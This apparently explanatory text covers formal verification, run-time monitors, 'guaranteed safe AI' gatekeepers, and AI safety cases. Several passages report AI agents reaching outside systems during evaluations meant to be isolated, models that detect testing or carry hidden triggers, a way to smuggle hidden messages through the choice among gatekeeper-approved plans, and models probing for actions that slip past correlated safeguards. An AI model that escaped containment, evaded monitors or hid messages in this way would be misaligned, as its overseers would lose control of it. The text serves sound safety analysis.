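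Testing found faults in all eleven compilers. CompCert's proof didn't cover an early stage of translation, and six faults there produced wrong programs. One made the compiled program treat −1 as greater than 1. Two more faults came from an incomplete description of the processor. One type of instruction holds a 16-bit number, which can't be lower than −32,768. The description left out this limit, so CompCert produced an instruction containing −44,432. CompCert's developers had relied on another program to check such numbers, and it rejected the instruction.

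CompCert's developers extended the proof to cover more of the compiler's early stage. After using about six years of processor time, the testers had found no wrong translations in the version then under development. CompCert never showed the kind of fault they often found in the middle stages of the other compilers. A reply to Regehr's blog post *Trust, But Verify* says that when CompCert gained support for larger integers, Csmith found several cases where the compiler stopped with an internal error. Stopping this way is inconvenient, but much less dangerous than producing a wrong program that appears to work.

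### What a deployment claim assumes

The deployment claim is that the running system, in its real setting, behaves as the analysed one does. At least five things have to be true for this to give the protection people expect from a solution or proof.

1. The rules of the analysis match the world. At Überlingen, TCAS's rules did not allow for a pilot who obeyed the controller instead.
2. The objective is the one people care about. IronFleet met its specification, but the specification did not include something that many users would expect. In ACAS X, the costs determine how much collision risk is acceptable in return for fewer alerts.
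3. The inputs stay within the domain of the analysis. This can fail because a situation is outside the model, like an approach to parallel runways, or because a sensor reports the wrong position. In the second case, the system may give the right advice for an encounter that isn't happening.
4. The code and hardware carry out the analysed policy faithfully. Kingsrow lost a drawn game by misreading a correct checkers table, and rounding can make a network behave differently from the one in a proof.
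5. The domain is closed, meaning that the system and its surroundings affect each other only in ways that the analysis includes.

In chess, a player can affect the result only by making legal moves, so an analysis of the game never has to consider a player who changes the scoreboard. A computer program has no such boundary unless somebody builds one, and it may have effects beyond its intended outputs. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its AI models had reached the systems of three real organisations during evaluations that were supposed to be isolated. In August 2026, OpenAI published a technical report on a similar failure, in which its agents had reached the systems of the AI company Hugging Face.

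The five assumptions need different kinds of evidence. Engineers can test the code before they put it into service, and Fonseca and colleagues built a set of tools that automatically detects 13 of the 16 faults they had found. Whether the objective is right is partly a matter of judgement. No test in advance can establish that pilots will behave as the model assumes, so their behaviour has to be checked during the flight.

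### Checking the model while the system runs

A *run-time monitor* is a program that checks whether the conditions of a system's proof still hold while the system is operating. ModelPlex, which Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer introduced in 2014, derives such checks from the same kind of hybrid model that Jeannin and colleagues used.

One thing to check is the system's own decision. Jeannin and colleagues suggest a monitor that compares each ACAS X advisory with the safe regions just before it reaches the pilot, and replaces it with a safe one if necessary. In the example above, the monitor would reject "do not climb". As long as the assumptions of the hybrid model hold, this check guarantees safety from any starting point where a safe advisory exists, even if the table contains mistakes. The proof then has to cover only the monitor and its replacement advice, which are much simpler than the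 table.

The monitor might also annoy pilots by interrupting them more often, since many of the advisories it rejected would have been harmless because ACAS X would have corrected them later. Jeannin and colleagues were also considering two less strict options. The designers could penalise unsafe advisories heavily when calculating the table, or ACAS X could adjust the scores against them in flight, as it already does for advisories that would bring an aircraft too close to the ground.

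The monitor can also check whether the world still matches the model. Suppose that, under the model, the intruder keeps descending at 50 feet per second, so it should be 50 feet lower after one second. If it is only 30 feet lower, and the measurements are accurate to within five feet, the intruder is no longer flying as modelled. The monitor can report this immediately, perhaps long before the aircraft are close, and switch to a cautious fallback.

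But the monitor cannot undo what has already happened. If the intruder resumes straight flight while the aircraft are still in a safe region, the theorem applies again from the new position, just as a strong solution gives a player a new guarantee after an unexpected move. If the aircraft have left every safe region, the theorem gives no guarantee, even if the pilot obeys perfectly from then on. At more than 11 billion of the 648 billion grid points, the researchers found no advisory that met even the extended safety condition, so any fallback advisory a monitor used there would lack a proof of safety.

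The accuracy of the sensors also limits what a monitor can detect. A monitor that tolerates errors of up to 25 feet will miss the 20-foot difference in the example, while one that tolerates only two feet will raise false alarms whenever the readings are five feet out. A sensor that consistently reports a plausible but wrong height may never trigger an alarm.

A monitor is less useful against a mistake in the objective. One built from IronFleet's specification would accept a server that carried out the same request twice, because the specification allows it. A monitor also won't detect an effect that it doesn't measure. Comparing an aircraft's predicted and actual heights doesn't show whether its software has sent a message somewhere it shouldn't. To detect that, a monitor has to check the system's connections to the outside world, and its designers can only include the connections they know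 about.

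## The dispute over extending such guarantees to general AI systems

Researchers disagree about whether proofs like those for ACAS X could ever cover a general AI system, and so far they have relied mostly on argument. ACAS X chooses from a short list of advisories, and a few numbers are enough to describe an encounter between two aircraft. A general AI system might write software and also order laboratory supplies, and its designers can't list everything it might affect.

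### A world model, a specification and a verifier

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose that an AI system should come with a quantitative safety guarantee built from three parts:

- a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings
- a *safety specification*, which defines the effects that are acceptable
- a *verifier*, which shows that the system meets the specification in the world model, and issues a certificate that other people can check.

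The work on ACAS X already had something like all three. The equations of motion were the world model, the minimum distance between aircraft was the specification, and a formal proof connected the two.

The world model is there because the most important specifications, such as "never cause a collision", concern outcomes and not just a network's outputs.

The best guarantee would be a proof that the system always meets the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues also accept a reliable upper limit on the probability of a violation or, failing that, an estimate of this limit that improves with more computation. The world model has to include every effect that matters to the specification and should be conservative where it is uncertain.

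Proponents want such guarantees mainly because testers can miss things. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, and users got around its safety measures within a day of its release. Someone could also train a model to contain a hidden trigger that is cryptographically hard to find. A deceptive system might recognise when it is being tested and behave well only then.

Even accurate test results can go out of date. Dalrymple and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that covers a million miles without needing help, and infer that it probably fails less than once in a million miles. This is a little generous, since the 3/n approximation gives an upper limit of about three failures per million miles. But if people start driving more aggressively around such cars, the test no longer reflects the conditions the car drives in.

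### A gatekeeper for a water tank

Supporters would put a much simpler program, a *gatekeeper*, between the AI system and the world. The gatekeeper would let through only the actions that it can show to be safe. Supporters do not expect to prove much about the inside of a large neural network.

Suppose an AI system controls the water flowing into a 100-litre tank. Each minute it chooses an inflow of up to ten litres. The drain removes between two and six litres a minute, and nobody knows exactly how much. The specification is that the tank must never overflow. If the tank holds L litres, the gatekeeper allows an inflow of a litres only if

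L + a − 2 ≤ 100.

At 95 litres, the gatekeeper allows up to seven. If the AI system requests ten, the gatekeeper shuts the valve for that minute, and the level falls. The tank therefore never overflows, whatever the AI system requests and however it makes its decisions. This is the same kind of argument that showed why a weak solution works, because every permitted step leads to another safe level.

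Instead of a single prediction, the world model gives a range meant to include every rate at which the tank could drain, which supporters call a *sound over-approximation*. In more complicated settings, engineers can add a simple backup controller that they trust. For the tank, the backup is shutting the valve. The gatekeeper then lets the AI system act only as long as the backup could still return everything to safety, so the gatekeeper may need to look only a step or two ahead.

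Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, where Dalrymple worked when the paper appeared, funds research of this kind through its Safeguarded AI programme. It plans to demonstrate gatekeepers in narrow domains first, and has paid researchers to develop a language for writing world models. Supporters think electricity grids and supply chains would be suitable because engineers already understand them well.

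Less than a year after the paper came out, one critic called the approach vaporware. A supporter replied that the funded projects had barely started and that, as far as he knew, nobody had promised significant results so soon.

### The world has no complete rulebook

If something blocks the drain, the gatekeeper can approve an inflow of seven litres at 95 and the tank will overflow. The proof is still correct, but the world model it relies on is wrong. Critics expect such errors constantly outside narrow domains, because nobody can write down rules for everything a general AI system might affect.

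They point to what engineers verify today. Engineers used formal methods on part of the computer system that helped the Perseverance rover land on Mars in 2021. The methods ruled out certain mistakes in the system's design, but nobody proved that the rover would land safely.

Such guarantees are much harder to provide in biology. One proposal is to make DNA synthesis machines that will not produce a sequence without a proof that the risk is acceptably low. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of an unusually simple cell. A human body has trillions of more complicated cells, and an infection can take years to do its damage. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds says that the biological proposals would require something "like a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

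Supporters reply that a proof of safety doesn't require predicting exactly what a virus would do. A virus has to enter a cell to infect someone, so it might be enough to check whether any of its proteins could help it through the cell's outer membrane. A machine could refuse every sequence that might encode such a protein. This would also block some useful gene therapies, but a cautious model is allowed to reject safe sequences.

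This makes the problem smaller, but the guarantee depends on the list of dangers being complete. A sequence might cause harm by another route, for example if somebody used gene-editing tools to insert it directly into a cell. Predicting how proteins interact is also difficult.

Another suggestion is to give the machine a list of sequences approved by a biosafety board and prove that it can make nothing else. That seems much more achievable, because the proof would concern only the machine. People would still have to judge whether the approved sequences are harmless.

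People are harder still to model. A proof that a chatbot will never manipulate its users would seem to need a sound over-approximation of human psychology, and a critic asked how anyone could write one. Supporters largely concede this point. They consider their methods a poor fit for problems that depend on what particular individuals do, and do not expect these methods to produce safe chatbots.

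Supporters also recommend checking the world model with a run-time monitor, like those for ACAS X. One critic liked this idea but thought a real guarantee would make the monitor pointless. The monitor makes sense if the guarantee holds only when the world model is accurate, since it checks that condition, but "guaranteed safe" is then a rather strong name for the result.

### Harm is hard to define

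The specification for the tank does not cover letting it run dry. If the water cools a machine, the AI system could leave the valve shut until the machine overheats, and the gatekeeper would approve every step.

Adding a minimum level fixes this, but general harms have no built-in numerical measure. Critics give the example of misinformation, where a genuine photograph can mislead people if someone presents it as showing a different event. Whether it does harm depends on who sees it and what they already believe, and the system that supplied the photograph may have no way to get this information.

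Supporters answer that nobody has to define harm in general. Engineers can specify the conditions to avoid in one setting at a time, such as an overloaded power line. Different groups can read and criticise a specification written out in full, which they can't do with values that a network has picked up in training. AI systems could help by suggesting situations that satisfy the specification but people would find unacceptable, such as the empty tank.

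This answer works well for power lines but less well for the systems that prompted the proposal, which people value because they can take on tasks nobody specified in advance. Some critics complain that supporters justify the need for guarantees by pointing to the dangers of general AI, but use examples from closed domains to argue that guarantees are feasible. Supporters say that many narrow applications could add up to something broad, and that securing software and infrastructure would make a dangerous AI system less harmful even if nobody could prove anything about the system itself. Hatfield-Dodds also favours building verified software, but does not think it can substitute for work on AI safety.

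### Useful proofs may be too large

The programs in the verification competition have trouble verifying networks far smaller than today's leading language models, and critics doubt that anyone will prove much about the larger ones. A gatekeeper avoids this problem by checking what the network proposes instead of the network itself. The AI system can use any method to find a plan, as long as it also supplies a proof that the plan is safe. Checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one.

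A person or a program still has to find the proof, which will be at least as complicated as the world model requires. Supporters hope that AI systems will do most of this work, citing rapid progress in automated theorem proving, and they expect AI assistants to help people write world models as well. Critics accept that AI could find the proofs more readily than they accept that it could help write the models. A theorem prover can confirm that a proof is valid, but not that a model of a human cell has left nothing out. If only a superhuman AI could write that model, the model would come too late to make the first superhuman AI safe.

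Even if a gatekeeper approves only safe plans, an AI system can send a hidden message through its choice among them. If there are 1,024 acceptable plans, the message can carry ten bits. Supporters therefore suggest sometimes requiring the system to prove that its answer is the only correct one. It could then communicate at most one bit, by answering or declining to answer.

Most practical problems have more than one good answer, just as most games have more than one optimal policy. A fixed rule for breaking ties, like Takizawa's in Othello, would pick one answer. The AI system would then have to prove that the rule picks its plan over every alternative, which could be much harder than proving that the plan is safe.

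Finally, a customer who receives a valid proof needs to know that it describes the machine they are using. If they are using a chatbot on a distant server, they can't inspect the machine. Supporters suggest cryptographic signatures and tamper-resistant hardware, which could show that nobody has swapped the software but would not reveal a defect in the chip.

### Rice's theorem

In a widely reported paper, Manuel Alfonseca and others argue from the theory of computation that nobody can ensure that a sufficiently complex AI will avoid every unsafe action. Some people think this mathematical argument has already settled the dispute. In its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge points out that, on the popular reading of the claim, the whole field of formal verification would look like a poor use of resources.

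Such claims usually rest on a theorem that Henry Rice published in 1953. Rice proved that if a property depends only on what a program outputs for each input, and some programs have the property and others don't, then no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property.

Suppose we had a checker that could always determine whether a program will ever print "launch". Given any program P, we could write a new program that runs P with its output hidden and then prints "launch". The new program would print "launch" exactly when P finishes, so we could use the checker to determine whether any given program finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that, so no such checker can exist.

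The theorem rules out a single method that works for every program, but it still allows proofs about particular programs. For example, a one-line proof shows that a program that prints "hello" and stops will never print "launch". A verifier can also return "don't know", and a gatekeeper that refuses any program without a proof of safety will never approve an unsafe one, although it will reject some safe ones.

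In any reliable system of logic, some safe programs cannot be proved safe. If every safe program had a proof, we could check any program by running it to see whether it prints "launch" while also searching for a proof that it never does. One of the two would eventually succeed, and we would have the impossible checker. Engineers can usually avoid programs that lack a proof by writing one that is easier to reason about. They have less control over a trained network, or over an AI agent that writes and runs code as it works. A gatekeeper would have to require a proof for that code as well.

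Rice's theorem also assumes unlimited memory. A real computer with n bits of memory has at most 2ⁿ states. If it receives no outside input and its next state depends only on the current one, it must stop or repeat a state within 2ⁿ steps. Once it repeats a state, it repeats the same loop forever, so in principle we could learn everything it will ever print by watching it for 2ⁿ steps. Finite games can be solved for the same reason.

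The remaining obstacle, as in chess, is the number of possible states. A single kilobyte of memory has 8,192 bits, which gives about 10²⁴⁶⁶ states. Nobody can check them one by one, so a proof has to use some regularity in the program, and we may not be able to find any in a trained network. Rice's theorem also has no bearing on the critics' other objections. For example, even a perfect check for whether a program prints the word "launch" would not show whether printing it was connected to a missile.

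### Arguing for safety without a complete proof

Other dangerous industries often rely on a *safety case*. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) define this in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A safety case can combine test results, proofs, and evidence about how people run the system. A proof that a gatekeeper's code is correct could be one part of it.

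Dalrymple and colleagues also call for safety cases, so the disagreement is mostly about how much of the argument has to be mathematical. They compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4 per cent per decade. This is a good argument for theory, though bridge builders lowered the rate with safety margins and tested materials, without a formal proof for each bridge.

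On 28 September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines for its riskiest training. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes that developers should have structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for what it does. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new behaviour emerges as models become more capable.

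The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes some of the safeguards. Under the guidelines, developers should avoid rewarding models for cheating on tasks, track whether models can tell when they are being tested, attack their own sandboxes to find gaps, and keep tamper-proof records of what agents do. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the later use of a model inside or outside the company.

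IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report, describes OpenAI's proposal that several senior managers review each safety case and that any one of them be able to veto the training run. The run would also pause automatically if nobody acknowledged an urgent safety alert in time.

The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, welcomed the list but doubted that completing it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He worries about relying on a list of known risks, and a list of proved properties has the same weakness. He also wanted OpenAI to count attempted misbehaviour as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it. That seems right, because a blocked escape still shows that the model tried to escape, even though the sandbox worked.

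By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among the company's new processes. OpenAI now considers it responsible to train frontier models without live internet access, and has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the system that contains them. It uses several layers of protection so that one can catch what another misses.

The extra layers help more if they fail for different reasons. Suppose two safeguards each miss one dangerous action in a hundred. If their failures are independent, both will miss only one in 10,000. But if half of the actions that get past the first also get past the second, both will miss one in 200, which is fifty times as many. A capable model that understands both safeguards may look for actions that get past both.

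OpenAI has also brought in outsiders to examine some of its claims. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi reports that it signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November, though he thinks the arrangement falls short of an earlier promise to give evaluators the same access as employees. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months. They will assess whether

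1. training gave models no incentive to subvert their developers' intentions
2. strong tests and simulated attacks fail to bring out subversion
3. models have not attempted subversion while OpenAI used them internally
4. monitors could detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

The second and third claims rest on looking for subversion and not finding it. That is weak evidence if a model can hide what it is doing, so both claims depend heavily on the fourth.
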